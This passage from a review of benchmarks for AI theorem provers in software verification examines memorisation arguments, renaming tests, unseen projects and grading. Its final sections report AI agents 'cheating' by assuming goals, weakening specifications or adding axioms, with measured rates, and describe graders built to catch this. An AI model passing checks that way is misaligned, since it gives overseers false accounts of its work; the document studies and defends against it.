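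Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest open collection of training data instead. Finding a proof there would show that companies could have collected it, which is already well known for seL4, but not which models trained on it or what they retained.

### The argument from dissimilar proofs

Several teams have therefore looked for signs of memorisation in the proofs themselves. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

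1. If a model had memorised the reference proof, it would reproduce that proof, or something close to it.
2. The model's proofs differ greatly from the reference proofs.
3. Therefore, the model did not memorise them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and there is good evidence for the second. The first is doubtful.

Yang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence from VeruSAGE-Bench. They compared the proof lines that Claude Sonnet 4.5 added to each task with the lines that the human developers had written, using Jaccard similarity. For two sets of lines *A* and *B*, this is

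J(*A*, *B*) = (number of lines in both) / (number of lines in at least one).

Suppose a human proof has lines *a*, *b* and *c*, and the model writes *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*. The two proofs share two of six distinct lines, so their similarity is 33%, even though the model has reproduced two thirds of the human proof.

The median similarity in VeruSAGE-Bench was 6.5%, but this may understate the overlap because Sonnet 4.5's proofs are much longer than the human ones. On the tasks it solved, it added a median of 24 lines, against 9 in the human proofs. The table shows what Jaccard similarity would be for proofs of exactly those lengths.

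| Human lines that the model reproduces | Calculation | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 2/31 | 6.5% |
| 6 of 9 | 6/27 | 22% |
| 9 of 9 | 9/24 | 37.5% |

A model could therefore repeat the whole human proof, add 15 lines, and still score below 40%. Yang and colleagues report that 86% of the model's proofs share less than a quarter of their lines with the human proof. If this quarter is also a Jaccard similarity, a proof containing six of the nine human lines could be among them. The additional lines are often unnecessary. Verus still accepts one of the proofs they print after 16 of its lines are deleted.

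The 6.5% is also the median over 830 tasks, of which Sonnet 4.5 solved only 688. The failed attempts it includes may have less in common with the human proofs, which would lower the median.

Feedback from the checker further weakens the first premise. An agent that starts from a partly memorised proof will change it each time Verus reports an error, so the final text may look quite different from what the model had memorised. It would be better to compare the human proof with the model's first draft, which the published logs should make possible.

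The same feedback is stronger evidence against word-for-word recall than the overlap figures are. A model that recited the whole reference proof would pass at its first attempt, but Sonnet 4.5 passed only 3% of the tasks that way, so such recitation explains very little of its 81% success rate. It could still have remembered most of a proof, made a mistake in one line and corrected it later.

Differences in method are more informative than differences in wording. In 11 tasks from a memory allocator, the developers used Verus's special solver for non-linear arithmetic and Sonnet 4.5 did not. The model failed four of these tasks. It proved the other seven with lemmas from Verus's arithmetic library, so it did more than rephrase the human proofs.

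He and colleagues measured how similar their system's seL4 proofs were to the human ones. The similarity was low, and it fell as the proofs got longer. They argue that it would have stayed high at every length if the system were reproducing memorised proofs.

This is true only if the model has memorised the proofs perfectly. In a tactic proof, one different step leads to different goals, and the human's later steps may no longer apply. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of repeating the human's next step while it is on the human's path, and that its proof has nothing in common with the human one after it leaves. On average, it would reproduce about 86% of a two-step proof, 59% of a ten-step proof and 40% of a twenty-step proof. Similarity would fall with length even though the model had memorised each step equally well. Part of the final text also comes from the system's repairs and from Sledgehammer,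 not from the model.

One example from He and colleagues is more persuasive. The human proof of an seL4 theorem about memory faults is a single compound command that cites several lemmas about fault registers. Their system proved the theorem in 29 steps without those lemmas or Sledgehammer. It is hard to see how a model could get this proof by remembering the human one. But they chose the example to illustrate a success, so it does not show how often the system finds proofs so different from the human ones.

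### When the proofs are identical

A proof identical to the human one is not conclusive evidence of memorisation either, because short proofs often coincide. Among theorems with one- or two-line reference proofs, 16.7% of the successful proofs from He and colleagues' system matched the human proof exactly. Readers cannot interpret this figure without knowing how often a model matches the human proof on theorems it cannot have seen.

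Bayazıt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 wrote exactly the same proof of a theorem about Haskell's unit type, given only the statement and the file's imports. The proof was three tactics long and much simpler than the original. Both models could have learned it from another source, but two competent provers might well write such a short proof independently.

Their study is a cleaner test than the others in one respect, because the models received no error messages that could have led them to change their proofs. In hs-to-coq, every proof identical to the original was short, but in Verdi some longer ones were also identical. Bayazıt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have known those proofs already. This is reasonable, since a long proof is unlikely to match by chance, but the prompt could also explain the matches. With the full context, a model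 could see the earlier proofs in the file and might have reproduced the reference proof by adapting a near-duplicate. If the same long proofs also appeared when the prompt contained only the statement and imports, memory would be a much better explanation.

The overall scores suggest that simple recall was uncommon in Verdi. A model that had memorised a proof might recognise the theorem from its statement, yet GPT-4o lost more than three quarters of its successes when the prompt contained only the statement and imports. The lower score is not a strict upper limit on how many proofs the model had memorised, however. The text above a theorem in its file also preceded the proof in any copy of the file in the training data, so it might help a model to recall the proof as well as to construct one.

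### Two other arguments against memorisation

Xin and colleagues argue from difficulty rather than similarity. They cannot rule out that the models they tested trained on VeriSoftBench's public repositories, but they point out that models fail more often as dependency depth, the length of a theorem's longest chain of dependencies, increases. They conclude that memorisation alone is not enough for these tasks. Their reasoning seems to be that a model could recite a memorised proof just as easily whatever the theorem's depth.

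Success does seem to fall as depth increases. With the curated context, Gemini 3 Pro proved 38.0% of theorems at depths of one to three, 25.5% at four to six and 21.1% at seven or more. The exact values are unreliable, because all three are below the reported overall rate of 41.0%, which is impossible if these groups include every task. But the correlation between depth and success is also negative within repositories (−0.21), so the decline is not just a difference between easy and hard projects.

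The conclusion is correct but weak, because few people would claim that a model's successes come from memory alone. A model that had memorised only the easiest proofs would produce the same pattern. Deep theorems tend to have longer proofs, which are harder to remember exactly, and other projects and tutorials may copy the shallow ones most often. Bisharat and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models memorise a text better when it occurs many times in the training data. The depth result therefore doesn't establish whether the 38% at shallow depths came from reasoning or recall.

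The other argument is based on two small models that He and colleagues fine-tuned on seL4. Before fine-tuning, the models proved almost nothing. If they had memorised seL4's public proofs in their original training, one might expect them to have proved more.

This is good evidence that the two models could not recite seL4 proofs in that test, but the test was poorly suited to eliciting memorised proofs. The models had to produce the next step from an intermediate goal, but seL4's files contain only the steps. A model could have memorised a whole file and still failed to match a goal to its next step. The format does seem to matter, since an untuned Mistral model proved about 2% of the theorems in Lin and colleagues' earlier study of whole-proof generation. Fine-tuning might also have taught the models to connect goals with proofs they had already partly memorised.

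The result is even weaker evidence about larger models. Bisharat and colleagues note that memorisation increases with model size, and the frontier models in other benchmarks are far larger than these two. On 200 of the theorems, He and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger model that they did not fine-tune.

| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 alone | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
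| With tree search and retrieved seL4 steps and lemmas | 33.0% |
| With all of these and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |

Retrieval added about 20 percentage points. If DeepSeek could already recall the relevant seL4 proofs unaided, showing it similar steps from them should have helped much less. Some of the gain could still come from the retrieved text triggering recall of training data, so this too is only moderate evidence against memorisation.

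### Renaming experiments

In a renaming experiment, researchers consistently rename every identifier in a task and run the model on both versions. Renaming keeps the logic the same and is supposed to keep the difficulty the same, but the text no longer matches the training data. If the model scores lower on the renamed version, researchers attribute the drop to its having memorised the original.

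Bisharat and colleagues tested this method itself. In their tasks, a model reads an English description of a system and writes a specification, not a proof, in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. A program called TLC then explores the states of a small instance and checks the required properties. The researchers could therefore confirm that each reference specification still passed the same checks after renaming.

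On 111 tasks, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 28.3% to 18.2%. The usual inference, that about a third of its successes depended on memory, is unreliable here because TLC looks up properties by name, and 78 of the tasks required at least one name that the description did not mention. A model might guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not the random string `Octvcq` that replaced it. On those 78 tasks, the success rate fell from 11.3% to zero.

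The team then regraded the same answers, accepting any specification that allowed the same behaviour as the reference, whatever names it used. On the 90 tasks where this was possible, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5's stayed at 10.9%, so most of the original drop had come from the grading.

Unfamiliar names can also make a task harder for a model that has never seen it. To measure this, the team used the two Qwen copies described above, since they knew exactly which tasks each copy had trained on. On unseen tasks, renaming lowered the success rate by 4.9 percentage points. On tasks the copy had trained on, it lowered the rate by about 8.2 points. The difference of 3.3 points is the part that memory could explain, and with only 90 tasks even that could be chance:

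(drop on seen tasks) − (drop on unseen tasks) = 8.2 − 4.9 = 3.3.

A researcher with only the first figure would have attributed more than twice as much to memorisation as the comparison supports. Renaming can also fail to reveal memorisation. Training on a task raised the success rate by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points with the new ones, so some of what the model learned about the specification's structure evidently did not depend on the names.

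Proof benchmarks avoid part of the grading problem because a checker accepts any valid proof of the renamed theorem, but renaming lemmas can still distort the score. If a renamed copy of seL4 replaces the name `set_cap_valid_objs` with a random string, and the prompt contains only the current goal, no model can cite the lemma. The score would then fall partly because the model could no longer use its general knowledge of the library, and using that knowledge is ordinary competence. Listing the available lemmas in the prompt for both the original and renamed versions would remove most of this effect.

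Researchers have begun to change the names in formal proofs. Li, in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026), tests provers on an obfuscated version of the Natural Number Game, a series of introductory Lean exercises. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) renames only the variables and hypotheses of a Lean theorem, so a model might still recognise the theorem by its name. Rao and colleagues keep the names but spell out the types in about 70% of their statements, to make memorised statements harder to recognise.

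Bisharat and colleagues point out that the existing renaming studies of Lean and Verus code found lower scores after renaming, but tested models whose training data are unknown. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from memory and how much from the new names. To separate the two, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of an open model on different halves of a verified project, as Bisharat and colleagues did with specifications, and test both copies on the original and renamed theorems.

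A continuation test measures recall without asking for a proof. Bisharat and colleagues told each model which repository a published file came from and where the file sat in it, supplied the opening 40% of the text, and had the model write the remainder. They recorded the longest run of tokens that matched the real file and compared it with the same measurement for a renamed copy that no model could have seen. The results did not predict which tasks models would do worse on after renaming, so the ability to continue a file may have little to do with success on the task. On a verified project, the same test would show whether a model can recite a reference proof, and comparing the result with the model's benchmark score on the same theorem would show whether that ability matters.

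## Tests on proofs the model cannot have seen

Comparing a model's proofs with human ones leaves a lot of doubt about what the model has memorised. A more direct test uses theorems whose proofs could not have been in the training data. Researchers have found or made such theorems in five ways, each with a weakness.

| Approach | Why the model should have no proof to remember | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
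| Code before its release | Nobody outside the project could read the proofs | Such projects are rare, and one project may be unusually easy or hard |
| Code newer than the model | The proofs appeared after training ended | A new project may reuse old material |
| Theorems nobody has proved | No proof exists | The theorem may be false |
| Altered versions of old tasks | The text no longer matches the training data | The old proof, or the idea behind it, may still work |
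| Newly generated tasks | The statement did not exist before | The tasks may not resemble real verification work |

### Code that was not yet public

Yang and colleagues received the code of Atmosphere, the verified operating system in Rust, from its developers in late November 2025, before its public release. The five models in the table below had all finished training by then. Atmosphere supplied 157 of the 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. The table shows the models' success rates with a general coding agent, and includes NRKernel, the verified page table, because it is the public project most like Atmosphere.

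| Model | Atmosphere (unreleased) | NRKernel (public) | All 849 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 74% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 91% | 94% |

The two strongest models did about as well on Atmosphere as on the whole benchmark, and Yang and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not explain the models' scores. The result is good evidence against the most damaging possibility, that Sonnet 4.5 was reproducing most of its proofs for the public projects from memory. If it had been, its score should have fallen sharply on a project it had never seen.

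Memory of published proofs could still have a smaller effect on the scores. With 157 tasks, chance alone could move Sonnet 4.5's score on Atmosphere by about six points either way. Differences in difficulty matter more, because the same model's success rate on the other projects ranges from 37% to 100%. If memory added ten points to its scores on public projects, and Atmosphere happened to be ten points easier than those projects, the scores would look the same as they do now.

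Comparing Atmosphere with NRKernel reduces this uncertainty. Both are low-level operating system code, and their task files have similar average lengths (about 1,300 and 1,200 lines). Both hide many definitions, so proofs elsewhere in the project have to rely on lemmas about them. Sonnet 4.5 scored nine points higher on the unreleased project than on the public one, and Opus 4.5 scored two points higher. The two kernels can still differ in difficulty, but a large memorization effect would have raised scores on the public project instead.

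The weaker models dropped the most on Atmosphere, which is some evidence that memorisation does not explain the high scores on public projects. GPT-5 and o4-mini scored seven or eight points below their overall rates, while the three Claude models stayed within two points of theirs. Larger models tend to memorise more, so if memorisation explained the high scores, the strongest models should have dropped the most. The evidence is weakest for Opus 4.5, which solves nearly everything and so has little room to show a difference.

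### Code newer than the model

Unreleased projects are hard to obtain, so other teams use public ones that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Thompson and colleagues did this to test Rango, their Rocq prover built on a small DeepSeek model. They found two projects whose first commit on GitHub came after that model's cutoff: Coq-BB5, a proof about the "busy beaver" problem in the theory of computation, and PnVRocqLib, a library. They also ran two older provers that do not use a general language model. Tactician looks for similar goals in earlier proofs and applies the tactics used there, and Proverbot9001 predicts tactics with a small neural network.

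| Prover | CoqStoq (10,396 theorems) | Coq-BB5 (483) | PnVRocqLib (688) | Both new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | 32.0% | 38.5% | 24.1% | 30.1% |
| Tactician | 24.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 28.3% |
| Proverbot9001 | 19.3% | 21.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% |

Rango's success rate fell by only two points on the new projects, which looks reassuring. But the older provers can serve as a check on difficulty, since they have no general pretraining in which to have met the old projects. The calculation compares Rango's lead on old and new theorems:

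(lead on old projects) − (lead on new projects) = possible effect of memory.

With Tactician as the comparison, this gives 5.4 points (7.2 − 1.8), which would mean that memory accounted for about a sixth of Rango's score on CoqStoq. With Proverbot9001, it gives about one point (12.7 − 11.5), which would mean that memory hardly mattered.

Neither figure is clearly preferable. Tactician depends on finding similar proofs within a project, so its better score on the new projects may mean that they are repetitive rather than easy. Two projects are also too few to average out such quirks. Tactician proved two more theorems than Rango on PnVRocqLib but was well behind on Coq-BB5.

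A separate check uses a version of Rango whose prompt contains the lines directly above the theorem in the source file, instead of lemmas and proofs retrieved from the project. If the underlying model had memorised CoqStoq's files, seeing the text in its original order should have helped it recall what came next, and this version's success rate should have fallen more than the standard version's on new projects. It fell from 31.3% to 29.9%, a slightly smaller drop than the standard version's. Large-scale recitation therefore seems unlikely, at least for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

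*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a much stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. The paper's agent, also called RAIN, works in Rocq. It searches a project for useful lemmas, rewrites whole proofs and receives the open goals at each error. The new project was Parcas, a logic for reasoning about the running time of parallel programs, which its author uploaded on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the model's release. A release date is a safer limit than a stated training cutoff because outsiders can check it. The team ran RAIN and two general coding agents ten times on each of 100 random theorems from Parcas and 100 from CoqStoq.

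| Agent | CoqStoq, average attempt | Parcas, average attempt | CoqStoq, best of ten | Parcas, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | 89.8% | 93.3% | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Code | 85.7% | 88.4% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenCode | 86.3% | 90.1% | 91% | 98% |

All three agents did better on Parcas, which the model could not have trained on, than on the CoqStoq sample. As with Atmosphere, this rules out recall as the main source of such scores, but recall may still have contributed to the CoqStoq results. The CoqStoq sample includes theorems from the proof of the four-colour theorem, which is written in an unusually compact style. In a separate set of ten runs on that sample, all five theorems that RAIN never proved came from that project. The conditions also differed slightly, since RAIN could read the source code of Parcas's dependencies but could read only the project's own files in most of the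 other experiments.

A repository's contents may be older than its first commit, since its developers may have copied lemmas from their earlier work. Zhou and colleagues also note that general proof patterns may still be familiar to the model. The agents could also read Parcas's other proofs while they worked, so their scores show that they can extend an unfamiliar project with its existing proofs available, but are weaker evidence of whether they can start a project from nothing.

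### Theorems nobody had proved

If no one has ever proved a theorem, no proof of it can be in the training data or anywhere in the project. Atmosphere contained such theorems when Yang and colleagues received it, because its developers were still working on the proofs. In one file, 10 of the 13 lemmas had no proof. Sonnet 4.5 took 12 minutes and $11 to produce a version of the file that Verus accepted in full.

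It did so partly by changing the lemmas. Five of the ten had faulty specifications, and Atmosphere's developers confirmed all five corrections. One lemma stated that after you remove the first element of any non-empty sequence, the rest does not contain that element. This is false for [1, 1], which leaves [1]. After Verus rejected several attempts, Sonnet 4.5 found this counterexample and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates.

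Benchmarks normally forbid any change to the statement, so under the usual rules even a perfect prover could have earned at most five marks out of ten. Relaxing the rule is risky because a model could replace a hard theorem with an easy one, and here human experts had to confirm that the changes were right. It is safer to keep the statement fixed and give credit for either a proof of it or a proof that it is false, in which case the counterexample [1, 1] would have earned the mark.

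Sonnet 4.5 also finished 23 of the 25 incomplete proofs that the developers had left elsewhere in Atmosphere, averaging 13.5 minutes and $8.45 each. With the ten lemmas, that makes 33 proofs that no human had completed. The model could not have memorized finished proofs that did not exist, so these are among the clearest results on contamination. Many of the 25 came with partial human proofs, though, so not all 33 were written from scratch.

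*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026), named after the `sorry` that marks a missing proof in Lean, tests whether AI provers can complete theorems in real Lean projects. Rao and colleagues cite it for the view that benchmarks should keep adding new tasks. Unfinished theorems in active projects suit this purpose because developers keep producing them, and a valid proof is immediately useful. But a developer may have left a theorem unproved because it is false, as in Atmosphere. Once the developer finishes a proof, it becomes public and the task is no longer fresh.

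Researchers can also produce unproved theorems in bulk by running a verifier on programs. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used Frama-C to generate 641 Rocq lemmas from 131 C programs in SV-COMP, a competition for program verifiers. Of these, 203 state that arithmetic does not overflow, 153 that the program behaves correctly, and 285 that a loop invariant holds. Their agent, AutoRocq, uses GPT-4.1 and can query Rocq for relevant lemmas during a proof. It proved 198 of the 641 (30.9%), compared with 48.0% of 1,717 older lemmas written by humans.

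Nearly half of the generated lemmas have more than 100 terms, compared with fewer than 1% of the older ones, so it would be a mistake to attribute this 17-point gap to memorization. PALM, another prover based on GPT-4.1, fell much further, from at least 29% to about 10%, judging by the ratios that Tu and colleagues report. Both provers use the same model, and so the same memorized proofs, which means the difference between them must come from how they work. PALM writes a whole proof at once and then repairs it, which seems to work poorly for long statements.

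One result does fit the contamination explanation. QEDCartographer, which relies on reinforcement learning rather than a general language model, proved about 18% of the older lemmas and 21% of the generated ones. This contradicts the team's remark that the generated lemmas were harder for every prover. The result could mean that the language models had memorized old proofs, or only that they handle long formulas poorly.

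Nobody knows how high a prover could score on these lemmas because, as Tu and colleagues say, it is unclear whether a lemma is provable until somebody proves it. The loop invariants are the main worry, because a language model wrote them and the team tested but did not prove them. Even an invariant that is always true can produce a false lemma. For the counter in the earlier example, which goes up from 0 in twos, the claim "the counter is not 5" would pass every test. But Frama-C would then generate a lemma stating that no step can take the counter to 5, which is false because a step from 3 does.

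### Changing old tasks

Altering an existing benchmark takes less work than finding new theorems. For s2n-bignum-bench, Rao and colleagues made memorised statements harder to recognise by adding type annotations, which HOL Light users rarely write because the system normally works out most types itself. The team reprinted the statements in HOL Light's most verbose mode, which writes out the type of every part of a formula. The new version of the small equation about "*p* or not *q*", for instance, would state that *p* is a machine word each time *p* appears.

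The method works for only about 70% of the tasks. HOL Light can't always parse its own printed output back into the same formula, so the team left the original text in place for the remaining 30%.

Even where the annotations work, they change the formula only superficially. The names of the operations stay the same, so a model may still recognise it. More importantly, the theorem is the same, so the old proof still passes unedited. The annotations can therefore prevent recall only if recall depends on an exact match with the original text. Renaming disguises a task more thoroughly, but when Bisharat and colleagues tested it on formal specifications, more than half of the benefit of having trained on a task remained. Rao and colleagues don't compare scores with and without the annotations, so the size of the annotations' effect is unknown. It can't have mattered much for GPT-5.3-Codex, which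 solved only about 5% of the tasks.

NTP4VC changes the logic as well as the text. Xu and colleagues erased the assertions and lemmas that had made its conditions easy. They give three reasons for thinking the risk of contamination is extremely low:

- Verifiers generate these conditions temporarily and hardly anyone publishes them, so a model that has read a program's source code has probably not seen its conditions.
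- Existing automatic provers fail on most of the altered conditions, so proofs of them had never existed.
- Why3 does not store the steps of the original proofs.

The argument is convincing for complete proofs, but less so for the ideas behind them. The assertions that the team erased are still in the public source code. A model that has memorised the program could supply the missing assertion and then need only the two easier proofs on either side of it. It would first have to recognise the program from a long, machine-generated formula, which is hard but possible because the formulas keep the names of some of the project's data types and functions. Testing models on programs with newly written annotations would show whether this matters.

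The argument matters more now that scores have risen. In early 2026, the best model that Xu and colleagues tested proved about 2% of the conditions on its first attempt. Ganguly and colleagues have since settled 597 of the 600 in Lean with EasyProver, a system in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 divide up a proof and work on the parts in parallel. It proved 588 and showed that nine were false. The statements had been public for months by then, but the only known proofs were the few from the original study, so memorized proofs can explain very little of this score.

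The nine refutations are especially hard to attribute to memory, because Xu and colleagues had expected every condition to be true. The result also shows the highest possible score on the Lean version, which nobody knew before. A prover that can only prove statements, not refute them, can solve at most 588 tasks, or 591 if the three unsettled ones are true. Scores on NTP4VC are therefore comparable only if they treat refutations the same way, because the same result scores 99.5% when refutations count and 98% when they don't.

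### Generating new tasks

With most established benchmarks close to their maximum, Ganguly and colleagues built a system called AEGIS that produces new verification tasks from programming exercises on the website LeetCode. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes a solution in Rust.
2. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean.
3. The system runs both versions on the same test inputs and discards the program if any outputs differ. Of 2,356 exercises, 2,045 passed this and all the other checks.
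4. Another agent reads the exercise and the Lean program and writes theorems about the program. This produced 11,533 candidates.
5. A separate prover tries to prove or refute each theorem without changing it.

The exercises and many solutions to them are public, but the Lean programs and the theorems about those programs are new. The proofs must also handle details that a textbook argument would leave out. For example, to prove that a program always returns a result, the prover has to show that no addition overflows and no index falls outside its array, even if these bounds don't affect the mathematical answer.

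EasyProver had 30 minutes for each theorem in a sample of 2,000. It proved 1,054 (52.7%), a much lower rate than on NTP4VC. The two sets differ in difficulty and the unsolved theorems may include false ones, so the drop does not measure memorisation. The team had removed statements for which a testing tool found a counterexample, but such tools miss some errors. EasyProver left 943 theorems unsolved and refuted none. Either the testing tool caught nearly all the false statements, or the remaining ones were too hard for EasyProver to refute in half an hour.

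The total score also depends heavily on the mix of theorems the specification agent writes. EasyProver proved 84.1% of the theorems about edge cases, but only 31.0% of those that set out a full contract for the program.

AEGIS's supply of exercises is unlimited, but they are less realistic than real verified software. AEGIS accepts only exercises that a single function can solve without stored state, and it excludes hash tables and several other common features of Rust. Its programs have nothing like Atmosphere's hundreds of lines of specification or the long chains of lemmas in Anvil's controller. They also solve well-known problems, so a model may already have learned informally why each algorithm works, which it could not have done for an original design.

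AutoRocq's tasks are somewhat closer to systems software, since they come from C programs that other people wrote, but those programs average only 43 lines. When Tu and colleagues took 60 lemmas from real Linux kernel code, including routines for copying memory and strings, AutoRocq proved 12 of them, or 20%. Adding CoqHammer, the older automatic tool, raised the number proved to 18. Generated tasks can test whether a model can prove things it has not seen. For estimating how it would do on a new kernel, 157 tasks from an unreleased kernel are more useful than thousands from programming exercises.

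### Why fresh tests expire

A test is fresh only for models that finished training before its proofs became public. Atmosphere's developers have since released it under an open licence, so the comparison that worked for Opus 4.5 would not be a valid test of a model trained in 2026. Yang and colleagues say that each generation of models will need new unseen projects. The hard part is finding developers who will share a large verified system before they publish it.

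The same thing has happened to PnVRocqLib. Thompson and colleagues chose it because their model could not have seen it, but for Zhou and colleagues in 2026 it was an ordinary public benchmark. RAIN proved 93 of the 97 PnVRocqLib theorems it could process. That result is impressive, but the library's date no longer rules out leakage, as it did for Rango's much lower score.

Publishing a test's results can shorten the time it remains useful. The logs that Yang and colleagues released contain working proofs of most of the tasks, so a future model could learn the answers from them even if it never saw the original projects. Removing the successful proofs from the public logs and sharing them only with researchers who ask would reduce this risk, but it would also make the results less open.

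Regularly replacing a benchmark's tasks keeps it fresh but makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If one model proves 60% of the spring tasks and another proves 70% of the autumn tasks, the second may be better or the autumn tasks may be easier. Running the first model on the autumn tasks too would separate these explanations, if that model is still available. Models with downloadable weights are safer for this, because companies withdraw or update the models they host.

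### Private and open test sets

A benchmark builder could keep the tasks private and test models on request. Atmosphere was useful because it was in effect a private test set for a short time. Since a test set starts to lose its value on the day it is released, keeping it private can make it last for several generations of models.

But its results are much harder to reproduce. Outsiders cannot rerun the test or check whether a prompt contained part of a proof or whether the statements are true. Another team discovered the nine false conditions in NTP4VC only because Xu and colleagues had published them. In a private benchmark, the same errors would probably have kept lowering every model's score unnoticed.

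Keeping the tasks private is also hard. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the builder has to send it the tasks, so the company then holds copies of the statements and any correct proofs the model writes. A contract can forbid the company to train on them, but the builder cannot easily verify that it complies. Only models that run on the builder's own computers avoid this problem.

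Yang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for Atmosphere. They ran the models while the code was private, then published the tasks and logs after its release so that others could examine them. A benchmark builder who wants a longer-lasting test could divide an unreleased project in two, publish one half for inspection and keep the other for later models. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the private half at the start would let everyone confirm, once that half is released, that its tasks had not changed. The halves should contain different parts of the project, with near-duplicates on the same side, so that the published proofs don't reveal the private ones.

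## When an accepted proof should not count

A model cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem it has never seen, but it can still pass the checker without proving what the task asked. It might assume the goal, weaken the specification or add a convenient axiom. Provers allow all three because human developers need them, for example to postpone a difficult proof or to describe hardware they cannot verify. A grader therefore needs a stricter test than the absence of errors from the checker.

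### What counts as a valid solution

For a task cut out of a verified project, a solution is valid if it meets five conditions:

1. It proves the original statement, with every precondition and postcondition intact.
2. It leaves the executable code unchanged, along with every definition that the statement uses.
3. It contains no proof holes, even in helper lemmas that the model adds.
4. It relies on no axioms beyond those the task allows.
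5. The checker accepts it in the original environment, with the same prover version, libraries and settings.

Yang and colleagues gave their agents a prompt that states most of these conditions as rules for Verus. It forbids changing a function's specification or executable code, using `assume` or `admit`, creating or changing an axiom, and adding a lemma without a complete proof.

A checker that reports no error has not necessarily verified the proof, because the report covers only the files the checker read and the kind of check it ran. Frama-C, for instance, can check the syntax of a C program's annotations without trying to prove them. *From Informal to Formal* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports separate results for basic checking and for verification. In Lean, a build can succeed without compiling the file that contains the theorem, and the Lean community's checklist, *Did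 you prove it?*, includes a check for this. Dillies (2025) recommends confirming that the theorem exists, since a past bug in Lean could drop a declaration without a visible error.

A correct check of the right theorem can still miss an unproved step elsewhere. Lean's editor puts a double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if that proof cites a lemma that nobody has proved.

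Invalid successes fall into five groups:

| Kind | What has gone wrong | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed goal | The proof contains a hole or relies on a lemma that does | Trace everything the theorem assumes |
| Changed specification | The model has proved an easier statement | Compare the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy |
| Added axiom | The submission declares a needed fact to be true | Allow only listed axioms |
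| Malformed submission | The text contains something other than one proof | Parse it before running it |
| Trivially true statement | The task itself asks for little or nothing | Have people review the specification |

The risk that a model changes the specification depends on what it submits. In s2n-bignum-bench, it submits only a proof, which the grader attaches to the original goal. Verus annotations are mixed in with the code, so an agent returns a whole file and the grader has to check it for forbidden edits. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 43 Lean projects, avoids most of this checking by marking the regions an agent may edit. The grader copies only those regions into a fresh version of the project, which discards any changes made elsewhere.

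Comparing only the text of the statement can miss a change in its meaning, because the meaning depends on definitions. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of a set's greatest element, which must belong to the set and be at least as large as every other member. If a submission redefines the term to require only membership, a theorem about greatest elements looks the same but claims much less. Lwin's system therefore rejects new definitions that change what a name in the statement refers to.

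### How often models broke the rules

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents cheated on VeruSAGE-Bench when they had no tool for detecting forbidden changes. Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. When the prompt told the agents to run a cheat checker before finishing and to fix whatever it found, all three rates fell below 1.5%.

These rates are high enough to distort a comparison between models. Sonnet 4's cheating rate was 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, almost as large as the 14-point gap between their official scores (64% and 50%). With the checker in place, the remaining violations tended to occur when a model could not find a proof. Undetected cheating is therefore likely to add false successes on the hardest tasks, where a real success would be most impressive.

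The checker may also help agents find real proofs, by making them continue when they would otherwise have stopped at an invalid one. With both the checker and a copy of Verus's standard library, GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks, Sonnet 4 proved 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 proved 9% more. Yang and colleagues' experiment removed the two together, so it does not show how much the checker contributed.

The checker, which uses static analysis (examining the program without running it), can also reject correct proofs. Yang and colleagues report that this happened occasionally but do not give a rate. When a benchmark counts every flagged answer as a failure, as they did for the open-weight model Qwen3.5, each false alarm unfairly lowers the score. A person could review the flagged answers quickly if the rate of violations is as low as 1.5%, which is at most 13 of the 849 tasks.

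### How s2n-bignum-bench grades a submission

Because HOL Light proofs are OCaml code, a submission could contain other commands besides the proof. Rao and colleagues compare this risk to SQL injection, an attack on databases in which text meant as data runs as a command. Before running an answer, their grader uses an OCaml parser to confirm that it is a single expression. The grader also compiles the answer in the task's context to confirm that it is a tactic.

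Next, the grader records HOL Light's list of axioms before and after running the proof. Any difference means the submission used a hole or declared an axiom. Comparing the two lists works better than requiring a fixed list, because the task's setup file already has holes in place of the authors' earlier proofs, and only assumptions the submission adds should count against it.

Each attempt that the grader runs receives one of five verdicts:

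- `OK`: HOL Light accepts the proof and the axioms are unchanged.
- `FAIL`: the proof does not establish the goal.
- `CHEATING`: the axioms have changed.
- `TIMEOUT`: the proof exceeds the task's time limit.
- `ERROR`: the run breaks down in some other way.

In GPT-5.3-Codex's better run, 766 of its 2,284 answers passed the syntax check. Of these, HOL Light accepted 121 and rejected 594, while 47 ran out of time and four ended in errors. None received the verdict `CHEATING`. The other 1,518 answers, about two thirds of the total, were not valid tactic expressions, so most failures occurred before HOL Light tried to prove anything.

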